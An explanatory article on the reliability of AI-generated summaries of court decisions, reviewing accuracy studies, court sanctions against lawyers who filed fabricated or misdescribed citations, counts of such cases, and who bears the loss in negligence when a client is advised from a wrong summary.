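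That protection covered only the list of references, not the summaries. The researchers print one full example, about a snail farmer who claimed back the VAT on a tractor. The summary refers to Article 30 of the VAT decree, which is missing from the list beside it. The judge may well have cited Article 30, but the filter did not check the references in the summary.

The researchers also ran the model a second time on the same 50 decisions, with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The first run found 78 issues and the second found 83, but only 63 appeared in both. The two runs divided the case into the same issues in 30 of the 50 decisions. They agreed with each other less than the two experts did, so a lawyer who repeats a request may get a different summary even without making a mistake.

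This is the most useful of the studies for a lawyer, but the two people who did all the grading had also helped to choose the model and had written the grading guidelines. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, produced better output but cost up to twenty times as much. The scores are for the cheaper model, which was already more than a year old when the study came out, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

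The models improved over the three years, but the size of the improvement is unknown. The 4.74 for correctness is more than a point above PRODIGIT's 3.54, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the later study had different graders, shorter summaries and a narrower definition of correctness.

### Tests of related tasks

Several larger studies have tested legal AI on tasks other than summarising a decision. *Hallucination-Free?*, the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, found that between 17% and 33% of answers to legal questions from the 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools were faulty, depending on the product. Some of the faulty answers came from a bad search, which a lawyer avoids by uploading the decision. But a full summary contains more statements than a short answer, so it has more places for an error. The 17% to 33% range is therefore not a reliable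 estimate for summaries, whose error rate could be higher or lower.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without retrieval, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, on about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 American decisions. In the hardest tasks, the model received a description of a legal problem and had to name the cases that the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100 on these tasks, though a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it.

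The way the models failed is more relevant to summaries. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of all low-scoring answers across three of the tasks named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty. These figures leave out the good answers, so they don't measure how often the models were wrong overall. But they suggest that a model without the text of a decision will usually produce something specific anyway, as ChatGPT did when Judge Humphreys asked about his own judgment. Telling three smaller models not to guess made two of them express uncertainty noticeably more often, but it made none of them better at finding the right case.

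Models did much better at judging whether a given case was the right authority for a legal problem, with scores from 67 to 96. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70. Mistral-7B is unlikely to know American case law better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so scores on this task may depend more on a habit of answering in a certain way than on legal knowledge.

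*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents, systems in which a model plans several steps and uses search tools, on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, still made at least one error in 89% of its attempts.

That number sounds alarming partly because the researchers deliberately collected hard questions. For the 55% of questions that had a fixed answer, they had six other models try each one four times and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. A language model then graded the agent's attempts, counting an attempt as faulty if it contained any of 27 types of error, including errors in intermediate steps. An agent summarising an ordinary decision would presumably do much better.

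In the same study, among the fixed-answer questions that the agents got right, an average of 68% of the attempts still contained an error about the law or the facts in the reasoning. The exact share depends on the same hard questions and automatic grader, but the general point also applies to summaries. A lawyer who checks that a summary has the right outcome has learned less than it might seem about whether the reasons are right.

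### From one summary to many

None of these studies measured how often a current tool's summaries would mislead a lawyer on an important point. The graders scored correctness or counted references, but did not separately count reversed outcomes, lost conditions or obiter remarks presented as holdings. The best expert grading comes from Italian tax courts, whose decisions do not bind later courts as many common-law decisions do, so the graders had little reason to check whether obiter remarks were presented as holdings.

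The studies also compared each summary only with its own decision, so a perfect summary of an overruled decision would have received full marks. None of them graded published headnotes in the same way, so they cannot show whether software makes more or fewer serious errors than the editors it replaces. They also didn't measure how often lawyers noticed an error before acting on it. Other expert evaluations exist, including a 2025 test of GPT-4o on Italian decisions about road deaths, and some may fill part of this gap.

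Even without a reliable error rate, we can calculate what a given rate would mean for a lawyer who reads several summaries. Suppose that one summary in ten has a serious error, and that an error in one summary does not affect the chance of an error in another. The chance that ten summaries are all free of serious errors is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a lawyer who reads ten has about a 65% chance of reading at least one that is seriously wrong. For an error rate *p* and *n* summaries, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

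| Summaries with a serious error | Chance of at least one in 10 | In 20 | In 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 46% | 78% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption. The generated summaries on CanLII, a free Canadian legal database, have a reported accuracy of 90%, which would imply the same error rate if it refers to whole summaries. The top row of the table matters most for anyone hoping that better models will solve the problem. Even at a 1% error rate, a lawyer who reads 50 summaries for a large case has roughly a two-in-five chance of encountering a serious error.

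The 65% figure also depends on errors being independent, which they probably are not. The Italian model's omissions were concentrated in a few decisions, and a lawyer working on one matter tends to collect similar decisions and summarise them with the same tool and prompt. If errors cluster like this, the chance of at least one error in a set of ten is lower than 65%. In the extreme case, one set in ten would be entirely wrong and the other nine entirely right, so the chance would be only 10%. But the average number of errors stays the same, so a lawyer who has any wrong summaries will tend to have more of them. They may also all be wrong in the same way, and then comparing them with one another would not reveal the problem.

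## What have courts done when lawyers filed unchecked summaries?

When a judge notices a wrong summary in a court filing, the judge's published reasons often show how the lawyer came to rely on it. In the two Australian cases below, the software described decisions that did not exist. In the American case, every decision was real but the descriptions were wrong, as in the *Orrin* example.

### Dayal and Valu

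On 19 July 2024, a solicitor represented a husband at a hearing about enforcing property orders before Judge Amanda Humphreys of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia. The judge paused the hearing so that the two sides could negotiate, and asked whether either lawyer had any authorities (earlier decisions that support an argument) for her to read in the meantime. The solicitor gave her a single page listing four cases.

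Neither the judge nor her staff could find any of the cases on the solicitor's list. Her staff asked him for copies, but he supplied none. When the hearing resumed, she asked whether he had used AI, and he answered that the list came from LEAP, which is legal practice management software. She later issued a decision about his conduct, *Dayal* (2024). According to the extracts in *No, Just No* (2024), a blog post on the case, he admitted that the cases did not exist, that no lawyer had reviewed the list or its case summaries, and that he had not fully understood how the research tool worked. The Guardian's *Melbourne lawyer referred to complaints body after AI generated made-up case citations* adds that he did not use documents that a person had verified.

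The judge had to adjourn the hearing. The solicitor apologised, paid the other side for the wasted day, informed his professional insurer and asked the judge not to refer him to the regulator. She accepted that the apology was genuine but referred him anyway, because lawyers were increasingly using AI tools and she thought the regulator should know about the problems. She left any decision about discipline to the regulator. Other judges, including the same court's appeal bench, have since cited *Dayal* with approval, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026).

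The same court decided *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)* (2025) six months later. A lawyer near the end of his career had asked ChatGPT for help with written submissions in an immigration case. He explained that the summary of cases it gave him "read well", and he used it without checking the details.

Some of the cases the lawyer cited did not exist. His submissions also quoted passages that were not in the tribunal decision his client was challenging, although that decision was real and on the court's file. The extracts in Hearsay's *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions* show that the court's staff spent a considerable time looking for the missing cases and asking whether they had the right tribunal decision. The Minister's lawyers had already filed their reply by the time the lawyer corrected his submissions.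 In a later article, Hearsay (2025) reports that he emailed the corrected version to the court without copying in the other side.

The lawyer's barrister argued that the case differed from *Dayal* because his client had withdrawn the false citations before the final hearing. The Minister argued that the lawyer's conduct was worse than that of the solicitor in *Dayal* because it included false quotations from the tribunal. Judge Skaros found that the two cases raised similar issues and referred the lawyer to the New South Wales regulator, which could take his age, health and remorse into account.

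### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky and appealed against his prison sentence. The trial judge had added two levels to his offence score under the sentencing guidelines, which American judges consult, because he had a leadership role. Steven Howe, his publicly funded lawyer, filed a main brief and a reply brief. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), three judges of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and neighbouring states, dealt only with those briefs and left the appeal for later.

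The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI tool that Westlaw's owner sells to lawyers. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe had cited for them, and two wrong accounts of the court's own decisions.

| What Howe's briefs told the court | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| The official commentary on the guidelines states, in quoted words, that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant in an offence | No such sentence |
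| In *United States v. Washington* (2013), the Sixth Circuit reversed a leadership increase on similar facts, holding, in quoted words, that helping with an offence without making decisions is not enough | The court upheld the increase, and the quoted words do not appear |
| In *United States v. Anthony* (2002), the court cancelled an increase because, in quoted words, no evidence showed that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone | The court did cancel the increase, but because of the counting method for that kind of increase. The defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and the quoted words do not appear |

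The judges searched other authorities for similar wording and found none, so Howe had probably not just attached a real quotation to the wrong case.

The summary of *Washington* gave the opposite of the actual outcome, which Howe would have discovered by reading the decision to the end. The error in *Anthony* is harder to catch because the briefs gave the right outcome for the wrong reason. A lawyer who checked only whether the court had cancelled the increase would have found nothing wrong, although the decision was irrelevant to Farris's appeal. Both errors made the cases look better for Farris. Asking for a brief on one side's behalf may make errors in that side's favour more likely, but the court did not address this.

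On 23 February 2026, the court ordered Howe to explain himself and to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority he had cited. He replied that an unnamed staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to create a first draft. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours, adding to the draft. He followed the same process for the reply brief, which repeated the false quotations from *Washington* and *Anthony*. He had not used CoCounsel for an appeal brief before, and no one had disciplined him in a 40-year career.

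Six hours would have been enough to read both decisions, which were available on Westlaw. Howe seems to have spent the time improving a draft he assumed was accurate. That is an easy mistake to make, because the draft already had case names, page references and quotation marks, which normally mean that someone has opened the decisions.

Howe admitted all of this, and the court took his candour into account. It still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and ordered its clerk to appoint a replacement, lock his briefs and reset the schedule for new ones. The judges sent their opinion to the trial court, the Kentucky Bar Association and their own chief judge, who could start disciplinary proceedings. They did not fine Howe. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait longer for a ruling on his sentence.

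### The duties the courts applied

None of these courts needed a special rule about AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had considered a rule that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked the result. It decided that its existing rules were enough. The FCFCOA, which decided *Dayal* and *Valu*, later issued formal instructions in a *Practice Direction* that applies to all its proceedings.

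The first existing duty is competence. Howe told the Sixth Circuit that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel, and the judges treated this as part of the problem. They wrote that lawyers should not use a technology without knowing how it can contribute to errors, even if a trusted legal publisher sells it. They cited the *Hallucination-Free?* study on this point and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, for the risks in general.

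Lawyers must also make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing. In civil cases in the federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats the signature as certifying that, after such an inquiry, the lawyer believes the legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Appeal courts use other rules and their inherent powers to similar effect. State judges take the signature seriously too. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025) describes a hearing in which Judge Maya Guerra Gamble dismissed a lawyer's motion because he had misstated at least six of the cases he cited. When he blamed bad AI, she answered that she was basing the sanctions on his "signature as a sworn officer of the court".

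The English courts took much the same position in a judgment on two cases. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, wrote that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research others did with AI. She compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or information from an internet search.

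In the second of the two cases, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research in a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank and a related company. Of the 45 cases cited to the court, 18 did not exist. Many of the other 27 did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the client's argument. One of the invented decisions carried the name of the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp called it extraordinary that the lawyer had relied on the client for legal research "rather than the other way around", and the court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

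*Ayinde* was mostly about supervision. A trainee barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She had also misstated a statute, writing that the council had a duty to provide housing when it only had the power to. The charity that hired her did not normally check barristers' citations. Sharp found no fault with the charity's paralegal, who had passed everything on to her supervisor and followed his instructions. The court referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator because he had responded inadequately when the council's lawyer wrote that the cases did not exist. It also asked the barrister's regulator to examine how her chambers had trained and supervised her. Sharp warned that in future cases of this kind, heads of chambers and managing partners can expect questions about what they did to prevent the problem.

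American lawyers answer for their staff under a similar rule, and the Sixth Circuit held that Howe should not have relied on "staff" to supervise the generated draft. Not knowing that an assistant used AI is also a weak defence. In an Australian case that Mondaq describes, a solicitor conceded that a paralegal had used AI for a list of authorities without telling her. The court still held her accountable, and referrals went to regulators in two states. Lawyers who sign other people's work therefore need to ask how it was produced or check it as if software had written it.

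The fourth duty is candour, which forbids a lawyer to mislead the court. The usual American rule covers false statements that a lawyer makes "knowingly", and Howe apparently did not know that his were false. Contempt of court in English law, which carries up to two years in prison, similarly requires that the lawyer know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true; negligence is not enough. A lawyer who trusts a bad summary has usually breached the duty of competence first, and candour matters more once someone has pointed out the error.

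The duties also cover summaries of other documents, such as the trial record summarised in a 2026 murder appeal in New Mexico. Anyone checking such a summary has to compare it with the transcript and exhibits, because the published law reports will not show what a witness said.

### How lawyers explained the errors

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 over a brief full of false statements about real cases. The brief defended a colleague at her firm against earlier sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations, nearly all attributed to real decisions, and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact. One misrepresentation was Hersh's claim that a 1983 decision reversed a sanctions award when it had affirmed one, the same kind of error as Howe's account of *Washington*.

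Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions" of the cases and that some "paraphrased summaries" did not match the originals. The judges checked the sources she named and found that Google Scholar had no summaries. Three free legal websites, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, did have them, but their summaries of the cases she had cited contained none of the false quotations. Her other two sources, Casetext and vLex, were generative AI products. Elrod wrote that if Hersh meant AI output by "paraphrased summaries", her answer was "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable".

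The court never established which product, if any, had supplied the false quotations. It concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not checked it. Her explanation would have been poor even if true, because it meant that she had put a summary's words in quotation marks and attributed them to a court. The government's lawyers in *Detroit Timber* had relied on a real headnote in much the same way 120 years earlier.

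Elrod added that the court would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility. The false quotations did not lose her the case, because the court had already cancelled the sanctions against her colleague.

In *Ayinde*, the trainee barrister first called the false cases citation errors that were easy to explain, and she denied using AI for her research. On the evening before the hearing, she filed a second statement saying that she might have unknowingly relied on AI-generated summaries at the top of her search results. Sharp found no evidence for this. The court thought that she had either deliberately cited false cases or untruthfully denied using AI, and that either would be contempt. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and others might have failed to train her. She and the charity each had to pay £2,000 towards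 the council's costs, and the court referred her to her regulator.

Her suggestion about search results was plausible in itself. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a non-existent case to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. A lawyer can therefore read a generated summary without having asked for one, and may mistake it for an extract from a website.

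AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American lawyer whose clerk had caught false quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Despite these errors, the judge granted part of the motion.

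*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from false quotations but kept the legal claims. This arguably makes a filing worse. The other side can search a decision for quoted words, but without the quotation marks the same false claim looks like the lawyer's own reading of the case, and someone has to read the whole decision to refute it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers similarly deleted invented cases but left the statements of law that had depended on them. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

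### Are courts more lenient when the case is real?

In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit said that citing real authorities did not "absolve" Howe, because he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. Nor are financial penalties obviously lower when the cited cases are real. In a public database of AI errors, Vaquill found 158 American entries involving lawyers that listed a sum above one dollar. The median sum, counting orders to pay the other side's legal fees, was $3,000. The $2,500 penalty in *Fletcher* was close to that, although all the cases Hersh cited were apparently real.

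Other courts have been milder. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which an appeals court responded to phantom quotations and misattributed authority with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton dissented. He thought the lawyer's errors had made the court's work harder than it should have been, and he would have imposed sanctions like those in recent AI cases.

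It is hard to tell how much the kind of error affects a court's response, because the cases also differ in other ways. Earlier in 2026, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that they had used more than 24 fake citations and misrepresented the trial court's order. Howe had three bad citations, admitted them at once and had a clean record, so he might have been treated more mildly than the Tennessee lawyers even if all three of his cases had been invented.

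There are decent arguments for leniency. Above the Law, a legal news site, defended a lawyer who had cited real and relevant cases with quotations that "weren't misleading about the holdings", and pointed out that judges rarely punished misquotation before a few well-publicised AI cases made them sensitive to it. That defence seems fair when the quotation is wrong but the description is right, because the court still learns what the case decided. It would not have helped Howe, whose account of *Washington* named the wrong side as the winner.

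A better argument is that lawyers can honestly disagree about what a real case held, which isn't possible with a case that doesn't exist. The justice who wrote *Hawley* dissented when a later majority explained what *Hawley* meant. An advocate's job includes arguing for a broad reading of a helpful case, and lawyers might stop if they risked a fine whenever a judge preferred a narrow one.

A false description of a real case is more likely to go unnoticed than an invented case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. To catch the error, the opposing lawyer has to read the decision properly, at the client's expense, and may not bother. If the aim is to deter careless filing, an error that is harder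 to detect needs a larger penalty. For example, if judges caught nine in ten invented cases but only three in ten misstated holdings, the fine for a misstated holding would have to be three times as large for the expected fine to be the same.

Courts would therefore do better to ask whether a lawyer who had read the decision could honestly have described it that way than to ask whether the case exists. The government's reading of *Hawley* in *Detroit Timber* would probably pass this test. Howe's descriptions of *Washington* and *Anthony* would fail it, and so would Hersh's account of the 1983 decision. The test would not add much work, because courts already have to read the cited case to discover the error.

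### How many cases have courts caught?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database covers decisions from many countries in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on false AI-generated material, and some in which the use of AI was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

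Most of the listed cases do not involve lawyers. When Vaquill downloaded the list on 12 October, 885 of its 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves. Lawyers appeared in 587: four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The proportion of lawyers is lower in Australia, where *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, found 87 cases of known or suspected AI use up to September 2025, ten of them involving legal professionals.

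These totals do not show how many lawyers misrepresented real cases. Charlotin labels fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases separately, but one entry can have all three labels. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The October figures show only that at most 587 entries involved American lawyers who had misrepresented a real case, and the actual number is probably much lower.

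The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the fall comes from delays in recording cases. The list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of all its cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more. Fewer detected cases could also mean that the errors have become harder to spot. Elrod observed in *Fletcher* that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

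These counts can't be turned into an error rate for summaries, because nobody knows how many filings relied on summaries or how many of those filings were wrong. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides about 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. Clio concedes that its count includes only the errors that someone caught. The 40 million is also the wrong number to divide by, because it includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a legal argument.

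The UNSW researchers list several ways an error can stay out of the record. The other side may point it out early enough for the lawyer to correct it, the judge may think it too minor to mention, or the court may not publish its decision. Sometimes nobody notices the error. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports on a Georgia case in which a judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on fake AI-generated citations. An appeals court later cancelled the order. Without the appeal, the false citations might never have come to light, even though a judge can detect an invented case with a single search. Wrong advice to a client is even less likely to appear in these counts, because it usually never reaches a judge.

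## Who bears the loss when a client is advised from a wrong summary?

An error in a summary is least likely to be discovered when it makes a client's claim look weaker than it is. The lawyer's advice usually goes only to the client, who can't easily check it and may drop the claim, and then nobody has a reason to read the decision. If the error makes the claim look stronger, the client may sue, and the other side's lawyers will then look for the mistake.

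Whether a false statement of law is caught can depend on who reads it. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), an insolvency case, Judge Mullen of the English High Court asked a large law firm, Pinsent Masons, what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI tool, which invented a rule granting that power, and the firm quoted the rule in a letter to the court. Mullen knew that part of the rules well enough to be surprised, so he looked it up. The junior had also asked the tool for an email explaining the matter to the client, and a supervisor approved it. If the false rule had gone only to the client, probably no one would have noticed.

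A client may take years to discover such an error. In England, a client generally has six years from the damage to sue a lawyer for negligence. A client who could not have known of the problem until later has three years from when they could have known, but no more than 15 years from the mistake. American time limits vary by state.

The summary may be gone by the time a negligence claim is investigated. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and solicitors professional indemnity risks* advises firms to save generated output in the client's file when they use it to prepare advice. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) recommends that lawyers investigating a negligence claim ask for the prompts and answers as well. In *Cork*, these ran to 59 pages and included repeated warnings to the junior to check the tool's wording. Without such a record, an expert could run the same prompt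 again, but the result would be weak evidence, because a second run can produce a different summary.

### What the client has to prove

In both England and the United States, the client has to prove that the lawyer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. The duty is rarely in doubt when a lawyer has agreed to give advice.

A lawyer can be wrong without being negligent. A lawyer who reads a decision and takes a defensible but mistaken view of an exception may have met the required standard. That is much harder to argue for one who never opened the decision, because they formed no view of the exception.

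The usual English test for professional negligence comes from *Bolam* (1957), a medical case. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell explain in *The evolving standard* that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts as proper. *Bolitho* later added that the practice must withstand logical analysis. American courts ask what a lawyer of ordinary skill and care would have done, and the client usually needs an expert witness to prove it.

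In mid-2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the taskforce thinks courts will probably find professionals negligent if they do not oversee an AI system's output. The statement does not bind the courts, but Mills & Reeve, in *FutureProof* (2026), expects it to influence them.

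The taskforce also expects causation to be one of the hardest issues in AI disputes, partly because it can be difficult to establish why a system produced a particular answer. This difficulty should matter less for summaries. If a summary leaves out an exception, the client has to show only that the decision contained it and that a competent lawyer would have found it, not why the model left it out.

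### A £200,000 claim

Suppose that a builder's defective work causes £200,000 of damage to Mrs Dunn's house. Her contract required written notice of defects within 28 days, and she missed the deadline. Suppose also that the court in the leading case held that missing such a deadline bars the claim unless the builder already knew about the defect. Mrs Dunn's builder may well have known. But her lawyer reads only a generated summary of the decision, which leaves out the exception, and advises her to drop the claim. Two years later, another lawyer tells her about the exception, but by then it is too late to sue the builder.

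Because the time limit for suing the builder has passed, a court has to work out what her lost claim was worth. If there were still time, she could sue, and her loss would be little more than the cost of the delay and the first lawyer's fee.

English courts use two tests to decide what would have happened if the client had been advised correctly. Mondaq's *Supreme Court considers loss of chance in professional negligence claim* describes the method, which the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019). The client must prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) what she herself would have done. Where the result also depended on other people, the court estimates the chance that it would have been in her favour.

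Mrs Dunn therefore has to show that she would probably have sued if her lawyer had told her about the exception. A judge who thinks this 45% likely will award her nothing, but one who thinks it 55% likely will treat it as proved and will not reduce her damages to 55%.

The judge then estimates her chance of beating the builder, which must be real rather than speculative. If it was 60%, the lost claim was worth 0.6 × £200,000, or £120,000. The judge would probably also deduct from the £200,000 any legal costs she could not have recovered from the builder even if she had won. If those came to £15,000, the claim was worth 0.6 × £185,000, or £111,000.

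The answer changes if lawyers disagreed about the exception. Perhaps some thought it applied only to commercial buildings, and there was a 50% chance that a court would have applied it to a house. If she also had a 70% chance of proving that her builder knew, and the two questions were independent, her overall chance was 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, and her claim was worth £70,000. A judge may also be more willing to decide a point of law outright than to put a percentage on it, in which case her chance would be either 70% or zero.

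A client whose claim would have failed anyway has lost nothing of value. Mr Perry, a retired miner, was in that position. His solicitors negligently failed to advise him that he could claim a further award for an injury to his hands. But New Law Journal (2019) reports that he recovered nothing because his injury was not serious enough for him to have made the claim honestly. His former solicitors had argued about the facts of that claim, which no court had ever heard. Nash, in *Perry v Raleys*, explains that a court may examine those facts to decide whether the client lost anything of value.

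In most American states, the client must instead prove the "case within the case", by persuading the judge or jury in the malpractice trial that she would probably have won the original one. If she succeeds, she can recover the full value of the original claim, though often only if the builder could have paid. If she fails, she gets nothing. The table compares the two methods, ignoring costs and treating the chance of winning as the court's own estimate.

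| Mrs Dunn's original claim | Chance of winning | Damages in England | Damages in most American states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails prove that the builder knew | 90% | £180,000 | £200,000 |
| The evidence that he knew is mixed | 60% | £120,000 | £200,000 |
| Lawyers also disagree about the exception | 35% | £70,000 | Nothing |
| The claim was already out of time when she first asked | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

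American clients with reasonable claims that have less than an even chance of success are the most exposed, because they bear the whole loss. English law also limits what a client can recover, since the lawyer pays only for losses within the scope of the duty he took on. If Mrs Dunn gave up on the house and sold it just before prices rose, she probably could not recover the profit she missed.

For smaller losses, suing may cost more than it is worth. In England, individuals can complain for free to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order a lawyer to pay up to £50,000. Otherwise, a client who dropped a £5,000 claim because of a bad summary will often bear the loss.

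### A reputable tool and common practice

Mrs Dunn's lawyer might argue that he used a reputable product. That would help if she alleged that he chose the tool carelessly, but she could still allege that he relied on its answer without checking. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit gave Howe little credit for using a product from Westlaw's owner, although that case concerned his duties to the court, not a negligence claim.

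The lawyer could make a better argument from the wording of *Ayinde*. Sharp's list of authoritative sources for checking AI research includes "the databases of reputable legal publishers". Those databases now contain generated summaries, so read literally, the passage might allow a lawyer to check one generated summary against another. Sharp probably did not mean this, because the other items on her list are official collections of statutes and judgments. A court would probably take the phrase to mean the decisions in the databases.

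He could also argue that most lawyers now use such tools. Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. But he would need evidence of a narrower practice, that responsible lawyers advise clients to give up £200,000 claims without reading the leading case.

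Even if many solicitors advised from summaries without reading the decisions, the practice might still be negligent. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, a Hong Kong appeal from the 1980s, solicitors had followed the usual local method of completing property deals. They paid the seller's solicitor before receiving the documents, and he disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, found them negligent because the risk was foreseeable and they could have avoided it easily. Reading a decision is also an easy precaution. If one summary in a hundred left out an exception like Mrs Dunn's, the expected loss from not reading would be 1% of £120,000, or £1,200, which is more than an hour or two of reading would usually cost.

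Some senior judges would not be persuaded by the argument from common practice. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI doesn't replace professional duty* (2025) quotes Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who told a panel discussion that having AI summarise a document you have not read is "crazy". Taken literally, this would rule out using summaries to decide what to read, as lawyers have always done with headnotes. His view is much more convincing as a rule about advice that a client will act on.

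Avoiding AI altogether is not necessarily safe, because the taskforce's statement also covers professionals who fail to use it when a competent colleague would have. One example is a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider using AI to review a very large set of documents.

### Cheap answers, limited retainers and consent

Mrs Dunn may have asked for a quick answer and paid only £300 for it. A low fee does not entitle a lawyer to be careless, but the lawyer and client can agree on a smaller job. English lawyers call their agreement with a client a retainer, and a limited retainer sets out what the lawyer will not do. In *Minkin v Landsberg* (2015), the Court of Appeal decided that a solicitor hired only to put an agreed divorce settlement into proper form did not have to advise her client whether the settlement was a good deal.

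Mrs Dunn's lawyer could have agreed to give a preliminary view based on a summary and told her not to abandon the claim because of it. If he had kept to that, she would have found it hard to blame him if she then dropped the claim. But a clause in the engagement letter protects a lawyer much less if he goes on to write "you have no claim", because that is the advice that matters most and he has to take reasonable care over it.

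The American Bar Association's model rules similarly allow a lawyer to limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. Under the official comment, a short telephone consultation on a simple problem can be reasonable, but not if the time is too short to produce advice on which the client could rely. Advice based on a summary that takes 30 seconds to read could fail the same test.

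Some contracts could increase the lawyer's liability. In *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), Hughes-Williams and Brain note that a contract may specify which AI system to use or set an accuracy threshold. A firm that promises 98% accuracy and falls short could be in breach even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Consent to the use of AI is also narrower than it may sound. A client who signs a letter allowing "AI-assisted research" has agreed to the use of a tool, but probably assumes that the lawyer will check the results. The taskforce expects professionals to be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works. If the lawyer told Mrs Dunn about the tool, she could not complain that he hid it from her, but she could still complain that he never read the case. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, also advises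 them to consider a tool's benefits to the client and its possible costs and risks.

Much more specific consent from the client could help the lawyer's defence. Suppose he had told her that nobody had read the decision, that summaries sometimes leave out exceptions, and that reading the decision would cost another £250. If she refused, he could argue that checking was outside the job and that her refusal showed she would not have paid for the work needed to find the exception.

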